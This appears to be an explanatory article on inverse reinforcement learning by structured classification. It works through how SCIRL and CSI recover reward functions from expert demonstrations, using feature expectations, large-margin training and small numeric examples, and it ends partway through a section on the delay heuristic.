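# Inverse reinforcement learning by structured classification: how SCIRL and CSI recover rewards, and where they fail

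## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why treat it as classification?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts with recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

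The practical motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write by hand, while demonstrating a task is much easier. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, and how often to change lanes. Although both could drive, neither felt able to weight these factors confidently.

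An observer with demonstrations could also skip the reward and train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. This is plain classification, also known as behavioural cloning, and it can fail in new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A copied policy may contain the rule "turn right at this intersection" and offer no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere on the map. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that a little more noise in the outcomes of actions can ruin a learned policy but leave the reward usable.

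*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced SCIRL (Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning). *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) introduced CSI (Cascaded Supervised Inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods use a classifier to recover a reward. They leave out the most computationally demanding part of earlier methods and rely on a resemblance between a formula from reinforcement learning and one from classification.

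### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. A policy π assigns an action to each state.

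The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) leaves the first action free: the agent takes a in s, and follows π from then on. The two satisfy the Bellman equations, which split a value into the reward now and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′)

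Q^π(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

with the sums running over next states s′. For a fixed policy, the first line is a system of linear equations, one for each state. Solving it is policy evaluation. Finding the best policy is harder, because the corresponding equation has a maximum over actions inside it:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′)

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest action value in every state. Gammelli and colleagues set out a classical result about such policies, the policy improvement theorem. If a new policy acts greedily on Q^π, the action-value function of a policy π, it is at least as good as π in every state. If it is no better in any state, π was already optimal. So a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to its own action-value function. Checking this takes one policy evaluation and a comparison of actions in each state, with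 no search over policies.

### The inverse problem and the feature expectation

In the inverse problem, the observer has the expert's policy πE (or a sample of its actions) instead of the reward, and wants to find a reward for which πE is optimal. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, because optimality depends only on how actions compare with one another, and very different rewards can lead to the same ranking. The zero reward fits every behaviour, because every action then has value zero and no policy is better than any other.

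Arora and Doshi trace this observation to Ng and Russell's paper, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) still starts from it. Every method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidate rewards.

Most methods of the period also restrict the form of the reward. A large problem has too many states to list a reward for each one, so the observer describes each state by a short vector of reward features φ(s) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = θᵀφ(s). In a driving problem, the features might be which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The observer then searches for a few weights θ instead of an arbitrary function.

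This assumption has a very useful consequence. Put the weighted sum into the definition of the action-value function, and the weights come out in front:

Q^π(s,a) = θᵀμ^π(s,a), where μ^π(s,a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

for an agent that starts in s₀ = s, takes a first, and then follows π. The vector μ^π(s,a) is the feature expectation. It measures how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate, with later amounts discounted. The weights do not enter into it. The feature expectation describes what will happen, θ describes how much the agent cares, and anyone who has computed μ once can try out a new reward for the price of a dot product. Klein and colleagues point out that each component of μ is itself an action-value function, namely the one for a reward equal to that single feature. Any algorithm for policy evaluation can therefore estimate it.

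In a toy example, a road has a smooth lane and a rough lane, and the driver can stay in the current lane or switch, always successfully. The first feature is 1 in the smooth lane and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 in the rough lane and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expert stays in the smooth lane and switches out of the rough one. Staying in the smooth lane forever gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the first feature. Starting in the rough lane and switching gives 1 for the second feature and then 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the first. In the other two rows of the table, the driver departs from the expert's policy once and then follows it.

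| State | Action | μ(s,a) | Q at θ = (1, 0) | Q at θ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Stay (expert) | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth | Switch | (9.1, 0.9) | 9.1 | 10 |
| Rough | Switch (expert) | (9, 1) | 9 | 10 |
| Rough | Stay | (8.1, 1.9) | 8.1 | 10 |

At θ = (1, 0), the expert's action has the highest value in both lanes, so the expert is optimal. At θ = (1, 1), the reward is 1 everywhere and all actions tie. In both lanes, the expert's feature expectation minus the alternative's is (0.9, −0.9), so the expert is optimal for every θ whose first weight is at least as large as its second. We can therefore infer from the expert's behaviour that smooth is no worse than rough, but not how much better it is, if at all.

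### Classifiers that maximise a score

A multi-class classifier is trained on labeled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) to assign each input x one label y from a finite set. Many classifiers do this with a score function wᵀψ(x,y), a weighted sum of the features ψ(x,y) of an input-label pair, and predict the label with the highest score. Training chooses the weights w. If the inputs are states and the labels are the expert's actions, the natural measure of failure is the classification error εc, which is the probability, over states the expert visits, that the classifier predicts a different action from the expert's.

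One way to choose w is the large-margin approach, which requires the correct label to win by a clear distance. It minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ max_y ( wᵀψ(xᵢ,y) + L(xᵢ,y) ) − wᵀψ(xᵢ,yᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where N is the number of examples, L is zero for the correct label and, in the simplest version, 1 for any other, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose the correct label "brake" scores 2.0 and its nearest rival "steer left" scores 1.4. The prediction is right, but with the margin added the rival reaches 2.4, so the example still costs 0.4. Only a lead of 1 or more makes the cost zero. Setting all weights to zero does not help either, since every label then ties and each example costs a full 1. The objective is convex, with kinks where the leading label changes, and subgradient descent, a version of gradient descent that tolerates kinks, can minimise it.

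Classification is called "structured" when each label has parts that depend on one another, as in a parse of a sentence or a route across a map. L can then be larger for labels that are further from the correct one.

### The cost of planning inside the loop

By 2012 there were many algorithms for the inverse problem, and almost all of them repeatedly solved the forward problem. The classic example is Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which looks for a policy π whose feature expectation μ(π), averaged over starting states, matches the expert's, μ(πE). If μ(π) is within ε of μ(πE), the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for every reward whose weight vector has length at most 1, so matching features is enough even if the expert's true weights are unknown.

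The method starts from an arbitrary policy and keeps a point m, at first the feature expectation of that policy. A round has four steps:

1. Guess a reward by setting θ = μ(πE) − m, which favours whatever the expert accumulates more of.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the reward θᵀφ(s).
3. Compute or estimate the feature expectation of this new policy.
4. Draw the line from m to the new feature expectation, and move m to the point on it closest to μ(πE). Stop if the remaining distance is at most ε; otherwise go back to step 1.

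If the car on the toy road starts in the smooth lane and the arbitrary first policy switches lanes at every step, that policy accumulates about (5.26, 4.74). The expert accumulates (10, 0), so the first guess at the reward weights is the difference, θ = (4.74, −4.74). The optimal policy for this reward is the expert's own, and the method stops after one round. If the expert's real weights were (1, 0), the method has not found them. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their guarantee covers how well the resulting policy performs, and that the method may never recover the true reward.

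Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), where k is the number of features. Actual runs are shorter than this bound suggests. Abbeel and Ng used 30 rounds in their driving simulator, and Klein and colleagues later ran the method for 70 rounds on a highway problem with 729 features.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Value iteration, a basic way to carry it out, sweeps through all the states, updating each value with the maximum over actions, until the values settle. On Abbeel and Ng's other test problem, a 128 by 128 grid, each sweep covers 16,384 states, and each round needs many sweeps to solve for a new reward. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities. Without them, every round requires a full reinforcement learning run by trial and error. On the highway problem, Klein and colleagues gave the projection method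 an exact model, and its 70 rounds still took roughly a hundred times as long as one run of SCIRL on 400 recorded transitions.

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) had already applied structured classification to whole decision problems. Each input is a problem, such as a map with terrain features, and its label is a whole policy or route. The method looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than every other route on the same map, by a margin that grows with, for example, the number of places on the other route that the teacher did not visit. A map with 100 cells and four moves per cell has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to check one at a time. Finding the maximum over labels is a planning problem, and the method must solve it for every map in the training set at each subgradient step. This is practical for route planning,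 where search algorithms such as A* are fast, but in a general Markov decision process the repeated planning again takes a lot of computation.

Ratliff and colleagues also tried plain classification on the same routes, predicting the next step from local features. The classifier predicted 70 to 85% of steps correctly, but its routes still matched the teacher's poorly. This was one weak classifier, and they found it hard to engineer good features for it, so the result doesn't settle whether copying can work. But it shows that fairly high accuracy per step can go with bad behaviour overall.

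A third forerunner, *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011), does not need a planner. It looks for a distribution over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that stays as close as possible to the one a baseline policy would produce, while matching the expert's feature totals. Improving θ requires the average features under that distribution, and computing them would normally require a model of the environment. The method instead estimates them by importance sampling. It takes trajectories from any convenient policy, such as one that acts at random, and gives more weight to those with high reward under the current θ. The unknown transition probabilities cancel out of the weights.

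In a simulated car race with ten demonstrations, this approach came close to the expert's performance. A version of maximum margin planning that had to learn its policies by trial and error did much worse because each step used so many trajectories. On a 50 by 50 grid, ten random trajectories were enough to recover a reward similar to the expert's.

Collecting the extra trajectories requires running the other policy, and driving randomly, though harmless in a simulator, is too dangerous on a motorway. Often the only data are logs of competent people doing their work. Klein and colleagues knew of one other method that avoided repeated planning, by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov, but it applies only to problems in which the controller can impose any dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning methods still usually alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, according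 to Gammelli and colleagues.

### Highest score, highest value

A classifier with a linear score function predicts the label y that maximises wᵀψ(x,y), just as a greedy policy takes the action a that maximises θᵀμ(s,a). *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification*, an overview of SCIRL and CSI, calls one formula "curiously reminiscent" of the other. The similarity goes beyond notation. Training on the expert's choices pushes the expert's action to the highest score in each recorded state. If those scores were the expert's own action values, the expert would be greedy with respect to them, which is the condition for optimality. The labels are single actions rather than whole policies, so finding the highest-scoring label means comparing a few numbers.

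However, an ordinary classifier's scores are not the expert's action values, because its training doesn't relate the scores in one state to the scores in the states that follow, as the Bellman equation does for action values. SCIRL builds this relation into the features it gives the classifier before training. CSI adds it after training, by inverting the Bellman equation to compute rewards from the scores.

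## How does SCIRL turn a classifier into a reward function?

SCIRL keeps the classifier but replaces its usual input, features of the state, with the expert's feature expectation μ(s,a). This is the expected discounted sum of reward features that the expert would accumulate after taking action a in state s. The learned weights therefore apply to the reward features and define a reward function.

### One set of weights for the reward and the score

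When the reward is R(s) = θᵀφ(s), the expert's action values are Q(s,a) = θᵀμ(s,a), because θ is constant across states and time steps and can be factored out of the discounted sum. Klein (2013) derives the same identity in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse* for rewards that also depend on the action, with φ(s,a) in place of φ(s).

SCIRL trains a classifier whose score function is θᵀμ(s,a). For any θ that training produces, this score is the expert's action-value function for the reward θᵀφ(s). The classifier's weights therefore also define a reward function, unlike those of an ordinary classifier.

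Training adjusts θ to give the expert's action the highest score in each recorded state. If it succeeds in every state, the expert is greedy with respect to its own action values and therefore optimal for the reward θᵀφ(s). Klein and colleagues add that with exact feature expectations and a classifier that makes no errors, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Any other optimal policy would have the same value as the expert's in every state, so it would also be greedy with respect to the expert's action values. If the expert's action is the only one with the highest score in every state, that policy must choose the same actions as the expert. When the classifier makes errors or μ is an estimate, an error bound limits how far from optimal the expert can be.

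### The algorithm

1. Record state-action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) from the expert's behaviour.
2. Obtain an estimate of μ(sᵢ,a) for every recorded state and every action, including the actions the expert did not take.
3. Train a classifier with the score function θᵀμ(s,a) to predict aᵢ from sᵢ.
4. Output the reward θᵀφ(s).

In the analysis, the recorded states come from the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run frequencies with which the expert visits each state. One long recording approximates this if the starting state soon stops affecting which states the expert visits. The pairs don't have to form complete trajectories. *Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2012), an earlier workshop version, already emphasised that the method needs only single transitions.

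Most of the difficulty is in step 2, a policy evaluation problem that can be solved in several ways, depending on the data. This step is smaller than it may look because training uses μ only at the recorded states. On the highway problem, with 400 recorded transitions and five actions, it requires 2,000 vectors. The observer can discard these vectors once the classifier has produced θ.

Step 3 can use any classifier whose score is linear in μ, such as the multi-class support vector machines that Klein and colleagues mention. A decision tree would not work because it has no such score function. A neural network that took μ as input might predict the expert's actions more accurately, but its score would be nonlinear in μ, so there would be no θ to use in step 4.

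### The large-margin version

For their experiments, Klein and colleagues used the large-margin approach. The objective is the one given earlier for classifiers in general, with the feature expectation in place of the classifier's features:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ maxₐ ( θᵀμ(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a) ) − θᵀμ(sᵢ,aᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

L(sᵢ,a) is again 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action, and the expression in square brackets is the hinge loss of example i. Minimising J is equivalent to finding the shortest θ for which the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than any other action in every recorded state, with a penalty for each shortfall.

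The method minimises J by subgradient descent. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, had proposed this simple technique for large-margin problems that were too big for the existing algorithms. Let aᵢ* be the action that attains the maximum in example i. Then a subgradient is

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [ μ(sᵢ,aᵢ*) − μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) ] + λθ

and each step replaces θ by θ − αg, where α is a small positive step size. (Klein's thesis prints the sum without the factor 1/N, which has the same effect as dividing λ by N.) If the expert's action already leads by more than 1, then aᵢ* is the expert's action, the two feature expectations cancel, and the example has no influence on the step. Otherwise the step adds a little of μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − μ(sᵢ,aᵢ*) to θ. This raises the weight of whatever the expert's action leads to more of, and lowers the weight of whatever the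 rival action leads to more of.

Abbeel and Ng's projection method also sets its weights from a difference between the expert's feature expectation and that of an alternative. It needs a planner to find the alternative, which is a whole policy. In SCIRL, the alternative is a single deviation from the expert's action, after which the expert's policy resumes, so finding the highest-scoring alternative only requires comparing one score per action.

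Inverse reinforcement learning used margins to choose among rewards before SCIRL. Ng and Russell's first algorithms required the expert's action to have the highest value under the expert's own policy, and preferred rewards that penalised deviations heavily. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writes this family of methods as a convex quadratic program with soft margins and linear constraints from the Bellman equation. Off-the-shelf solvers can handle this program when the problem is finite and its dynamics are known. SCIRL mainly extends the approach to sampled states and estimated feature expectations, where any linear-score classifier can be used to find the reward.

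### A two-state example

In the toy road example, state 1 is the rough lane, state 2 is the smooth lane, and the actions are stay and move. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward features are state indicators, so θ lists the reward of each state.

With the features in this order, the expert's own actions have μ(1,move) = (1, 9) and μ(2,stay) = (0, 10). The other two feature expectations follow from μ(1,move):

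- μ(1,stay) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 9) = (1.9, 8.1), because after one wasted step the expert moves as usual.
- μ(2,move) = (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 9) = (0.9, 9.1), because the expert has to come back.

In both states, the expert's action minus the alternative gives (−0.9, 0.9). Deviating once means spending the next step in state 1 instead of state 2, and the discount makes that step count for 0.9. A lead of 1 therefore requires, in either state,

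0.9(θ₂ − θ₁) ≥ 1

Many rewards satisfy this. The shortest is θ = (−0.556, 0.556).

Subgradient descent reaches the same answer. In this example, it starts at θ = (0, 0), with λ = 0.1, a step size of 0.5 and data that contain each state equally often. All scores are zero, so adding the margin puts the wrong action ahead in both states. The subgradient is (0.9, −0.9), and the first step leads to θ = (−0.45, 0.45). The expert's action now has the highest score in both states, but it leads by only 0.81, so each example still has a hinge loss of 0.19. The second step leads to about (−0.88, 0.88), where the lead is 1.58 and the hinge loss is zero. Only the penalty now contributes to the subgradient, so θ shrinks slowly towards zero until the lead drops below 1 and the hinge loss contributes again. With a shrinking step size, θ settles at (−0.556, 0.556).

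| State | Action | μ(s,a) | Score at start | Score after step 1 | Score at solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move (expert) | (1, 9) | 0 | 3.60 | 4.44 |
| 1 | Stay | (1.9, 8.1) | 0 | 2.79 | 3.44 |
| 2 | Stay (expert) | (0, 10) | 0 | 4.50 | 5.56 |
| 2 | Move | (0.9, 9.1) | 0 | 3.69 | 4.56 |

The solution is the same for every λ up to 1.62. Above that, the penalty shrinks θ to (−0.9/λ, 0.9/λ), which points in the same direction and still ranks the actions correctly.

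The scale of the reward is arbitrary. A margin of 2 instead of 1 would have doubled both weights, but multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal. SCIRL returns one of the many rewards that make state 2 no worse than state 1, and the margin and the penalty, not the expert, determine the gap of 1.11 between the two states.

### What "structured" means here

SCIRL's labels are single actions, whereas labels in structured classification usually have internal parts. Klein and colleagues call the method structured because the classifier's features incorporate the structure of the Markov decision process. The objective J contains no transition probabilities or Bellman equation. All the information it uses about the environment and the expert's later behavior comes through μ.

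In the two-state example, a plain classifier with a separate weight for each state and action has four weights. If the recordings contain only state 2, training never changes the two weights for state 1, so the prediction there is arbitrary. SCIRL has only two weights, and the examples from state 2 alone give the full constraint 0.9(θ₂ − θ₁) ≥ 1. The resulting reward makes moving the best action in state 1, although the classifier never had an example from that state. The information about state 1 comes from the feature expectation μ(2,move), which already includes what the expert does after landing there. Estimating μ therefore requires another source of information about the expert's behavior in state 1.

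On the highway problem, SCIRL had 729 weights, one for each state feature. The plain classifier that Klein and colleagues used for comparison had 3,645, because it had a separate copy of the features for each of the five actions.

Klein's thesis illustrates the effect on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state consists of position and speed, and the reward features are 49 bell-shaped bumps spread evenly over the position-speed plane. Two states therefore have similar features if their positions and speeds are close. Plotted over the same plane, the expert's feature expectation μ shows a spiral that follows the car's swings as they get higher. Two states that are close together but on different arms of the spiral can have different futures, and a classifier that uses μ can tell them apart.

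Maximum margin planning builds the environment's structure into a classifier by using whole policies as labels, but there are other ways to do this. Francisco Melo and Manuel Lopes based a classifier on a distance between states, where two states are close if the same actions lead to the same places. According to Klein and colleagues, this classifier improved on one without the structure, but the distance is hard to compute and the method yields no reward.

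SCIRL also fixes μ before training begins, so the Bellman equation holds from the start, to the extent that the estimate of μ is accurate. Later work with neural networks calls feature expectations "successor features". Both *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) and *Basis for Intentions* (2022) write the expert's action values as successor features times a vector of preferences and fit them to the expert's actions, but the network learns the successor features as well. *Basis for Intentions* points out that predicting actions is then not enough to infer a reward, because a network can match the expert's choices with vectors that are not the discounted sum of any features. The method therefore needs a second training loss that enforces the Bellman equation.

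### Why the zero reward loses

A method that required only that the expert be optimal could return the zero reward. In SCIRL, θ = 0 gives every action the same score, so the classifier chooses at random. It is then wrong half the time with two actions and 80% of the time with the five actions of the highway problem. Klein and colleagues call this the worst possible classification error, which slightly overstates it, since a classifier can be wrong every time. But a classifier at chance has learned nothing, and training will normally find something better.

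The large-margin objective J is 1 at θ = 0, because each example contributes a loss of 1. In the two-state example with λ = 0.1, J is about 0.03 at the solution. If the margin L were zero for all actions, J would be zero at θ = 0 and could not be lower anywhere else, so the zero reward would minimize it.

SCIRL can still return zero, even for an expert that a plain classifier could easily copy. Suppose the expert in the two-state problem always moves to the other state. The feature expectations of the expert's action minus those of the alternative are then (−0.47, 0.47) in state 1 and (0.47, −0.47) in state 2, so any reward that favours the expert's action in one state counts equally against it in the other. If both states are equally common in the data, these effects cancel and θ = 0 minimises J, whatever the value of λ.

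The reward features cause the failure. Klein notes in his thesis, about a problem of this kind, that no reward that depends only on the state can explain an expert who always changes state: if state 2 is better, the expert should stay there, and if the states are equally good, moving has no advantage. A reward that also depends on the action solves the problem, for instance by giving 1 for moving and 0 for staying. Partly for this reason, Klein defines rewards on state-action pairs by default. In the 2012 paper, Klein and colleagues call the zero solution "really unlikely" rather than impossible, and they assume that the features are good enough to represent a suitable reward. Training accuracy can partly check this assumption, because a classifier that stays near chance on its own training data is a sign that no θ fits the expert.

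Constant rewards are a second trivial solution. With exact feature expectations, if every state has reward c, every action in every state has the score c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9. In the table, the two components of μ add up to 10 in each row. The expert's action therefore scores no higher than the others, so each example still has a loss of 1, and the penalty on ‖θ‖² makes a constant reward slightly worse than the zero reward.

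For the same reason, adding a constant to a good reward does not increase the margin. The reward (0, 1.11) separates the expert's actions by the same margin as (−0.556, 0.556), but its squared length is 1.23 instead of 0.62, so it incurs a larger penalty and is not chosen. This is why the two recovered rewards add up to zero. This reasoning depends on the totals being equal across actions. If the estimate of μ gives the expert's actions larger totals than the others, even a constant reward can produce a margin.

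### From the reward to a policy

SCIRL outputs only a reward, so obtaining a policy from it still requires solving a planning problem once. In the experiments with randomly generated decision problems in *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin gave SCIRL only the expert's data. They then turned the reward into a policy using policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, with a complete model of each problem. They needed the model only to evaluate the reward.

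The classifier from step 3 already defines a policy, which takes the action with the highest θᵀμ(s,a). Using this policy directly would avoid planning, but it requires μ for every action in every state the agent might reach, whereas SCIRL only needs μ at the recorded states. The policy is also specific to the environment in which the expert was recorded, because μ depends on that environment's dynamics.

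Suppose the two buttons in the two-state problem swap effects, so that "stay" changes the state and "move" does not. An agent that copied the expert and starts in state 1 will press "move" and remain there forever. The classifier's policy makes the same mistake because its feature expectations reflect the old dynamics. The reward (−0.556, 0.556) is still correct, and planning with it under the new dynamics gives "stay" in state 1 and "move" in state 2.

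An observer who only wants to know what the expert seems to value can use SCIRL without planning, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method requires planning in every round.

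## Where do the feature expectations come from, and what if only expert data exist?

The feature expectations that SCIRL needs can come from a model of the environment, a simulator, or recordings in which somebody tried other actions. Often the observer has only recordings of the expert. SCIRL then uses a heuristic for the actions the expert never took, which changes the kind of reward it can find.

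A problem with two states, G (good) and B (bad), shows how. From G, both actions lead to B with probability 0.8 and back to G otherwise. In B, "climb" reaches G with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the agent in B, while "stay" always leaves it in B. The expert values only G, so it always climbs in B. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward features again indicate the state, in the order G, B.

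### With a model of the environment

An observer who knows the transition probabilities can compute μ exactly. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the reward features φ(s) of each state, P_E the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The expert's expected feature totals from each state form a matrix M that satisfies a Bellman equation, M = Φ + γP_E M, so M = (I − γP_E)⁻¹Φ. Letting the first action differ from the expert's gives

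μ_a = Φ + γP_a (I − γP_E)⁻¹ Φ

where row s of μ_a is μ(s,a). The inverse is the expensive part, and Klein and colleagues point out that all the features share it. The total cost is therefore of the same order as evaluating a single policy for a single reward.

In the example, the formula gives (3.39, 6.61) for either action in G and (2.48, 7.52) for climbing in B. Even an agent that starts in G accumulates about twice as much of B as of G, because it soon falls to B and needs more than three attempts on average to climb back. For staying in B, the formula gives (0, 1) + 0.9 × (2.48, 7.52) = (2.23, 7.77).

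The feature expectations of climbing minus those of staying are therefore about (0.25, −0.25), so the expert is optimal whenever the reward of G is at least that of B. State G contributes nothing because its two actions have the same effect. With a small penalty λ, SCIRL returns a reward of about (2.02, −2.02), which ranks the states correctly.

### With recordings that include other actions

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the observer can estimate μ from recorded transitions. Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced LSTD-μ for this purpose in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). It applies least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), a standard method for estimating a value function from a fixed set of data, to each reward feature in turn. Earlier algorithms relied on Monte Carlo simulation, which required complete expert trajectories and at least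 a simulator for the other policies they evaluated.

The method assumes that μ(s,a) is approximately Ξᵀψ(s,a), where ψ(s,a) is a vector of d basis functions and Ξ is a matrix of coefficients with one column per reward feature. The true μ satisfies

μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ E[ μ(s′, πE(s′)) ]

Each recorded transition (sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ) gives a noisy version of this equation. LSTD-μ chooses Ξ so that the left-over errors, summed over the data with weights ψ(sᵢ,aᵢ), cancel out. The solution is

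Ξ = ( Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′) )⁻¹ Ψᵀ Φ̃

where the rows of Ψ, Ψ′ and Φ̃ are ψ(sᵢ,aᵢ), ψ(s′ᵢ,πE(s′ᵢ)) and φ(sᵢ). Again, one inverse serves all the features.

The recorded action aᵢ can come from anyone, but the second action in each row must be the expert's. The observer must therefore know what the expert would do in s′ᵢ, even if a non-expert action led there. When the data include such actions, Klein requires the observer to be able to query the expert in arbitrary states. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting such data by letting the expert act but replacing some of its actions with random ones. For the best estimate, they would start in states the expert visits and choose all actions with equal probability.

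A small amount of this data can be enough. In the example, with a separate basis function for each state-action pair, a single recorded "stay" in B shows that the agent remained there, and LSTD-μ then sets μ(B,stay) to (0, 1) plus 0.9 times its estimate for climbing.

Klein transfers an existing error bound for LSTD to LSTD-μ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for the worst reward feature is at most a term for what the basis functions cannot represent, plus a term of order √(d ln(dp/δ)/N), where N is the number of transitions and p the number of reward features. Because p appears only inside the logarithm, estimating 729 features takes little more data than estimating one. But the bound covers only the error at the recorded state-action pairs, so it doesn't limit the error for an action missing from the data.

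Klein also compared LSTD-μ with a nearly exact estimate on the inverted pendulum, where a controller must keep a pole upright. Klein used each estimate in the same iterative inverse reinforcement learning method, which learned its policies from recordings of random actions. As the amount of random data grew, the two versions improved in the same way. Klein infers that planning needs more data than estimating μ does, so LSTD-μ is already accurate enough once there is enough data to plan well. This supports SCIRL's strategy of replacing planning with policy evaluation. The test was favourable, though, because random actions covered the pendulum's states and actions well.

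### With a simulator

A simulator allows an even simpler estimate. For each recorded state and each action, the observer starts the simulator in that state, forces the action, lets the expert's policy choose every later action, and adds up the discounted features. Averaging K such runs for each state-action pair takes K·N·|A| runs in total, where N is the number of recorded states and |A| the number of actions. With the highway problem's 400 transitions and five actions, K = 10 means 20,000 runs. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the first 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so if each run stops there, the estimate takes about 880,000 simulated steps.

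Apart from this cut-off, the average has no systematic error if the simulator is accurate. If it isn't, Klein notes, the runs give an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity. Using the real system would require putting it into chosen states and making deliberate mistakes there. In either case, the expert's policy has to be available after the forced action, possibly in states where nobody has recorded the expert's behavior.

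### What expert recordings leave out

Recordings of the expert alone contain transitions of the form (s, πE(s), s′). They are enough to estimate μ(s,πE(s)), because they show the features the expert accumulated from each recorded state onwards. They don't show where any other action leads.

In the example, the expert never chooses "stay" in B. Suppose that action would carry the agent straight to G. The recordings would be the same, but μ(B,stay) would now be (3.06, 6.94), and climbing minus staying would be (−0.58, 0.58). An expert who climbs slowly when it could jump to G must value B at least as much as G. The same recordings are therefore compatible with opposite preferences, depending on where an action the expert never took would lead. The only rewards that make the expert optimal in both cases give G and B the same value.

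More expert data would not help. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies what an observer can learn from a fixed dataset in problems with a finite horizon. Even infinitely many samples leave the effects of untried actions undetermined, and without knowing those effects, the observer can't work out the full set of rewards that fit the expert. One fitting reward is still easy to find, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, by assigning 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others, but this reward only lists what the expert did.

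*Reward Compatibility* (2025) restates a related result under the name "bitter lesson". Suppose the data come only from a deterministic expert, and the observer accepts only rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the untried actions do. Every such reward gives the expert's action the highest immediate reward in each state the expert visits. The observer therefore learns no more about long-term goals than a copy of the policy would contain. Learning more requires an assumption about the untried actions.

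LSTD-μ cannot avoid this problem. If each state-action pair has its own basis function, the matrix Ψᵀ(Ψ − γΨ′) has a row of zeros for every untried pair, so it has no inverse. Klein's version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the matrix invertible but sets μ to zero for every untried pair. If several actions share basis functions, untried pairs get other values, but these are extrapolated from the expert's actions.

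Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) encountered this problem in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*. They recorded between 1 and 1,000 episodes of a trained controller on three standard control tasks and allowed no further interaction. An earlier method that used LSTD-μ inside a planning loop performed poorly, which they attribute to its dependence on how well the data cover the states and actions. That method also had to evaluate policies other than the expert's, which is harder than what SCIRL does, but SCIRL still needs feature expectations for actions the expert did not try. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, describe this as a weakness of both SCIRL and CSI, but it applies only to SCIRL because CSI does not use feature expectations.

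### The delay heuristic

Klein and colleagues fill the gap with one assumption, which they call optimistic: a non-expert action only delays the effect of the expert's action. In every recorded state sᵢ, they set

μ̂(sᵢ,a) = γ μ̂(sᵢ,aᵢ) for every action a other than aᵢ

Klein's thesis motivates this with the example of a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. A prankster in the passenger seat briefly nudges the wheel or taps a pedal. The driver corrects at once and carries on, having lost one time step.

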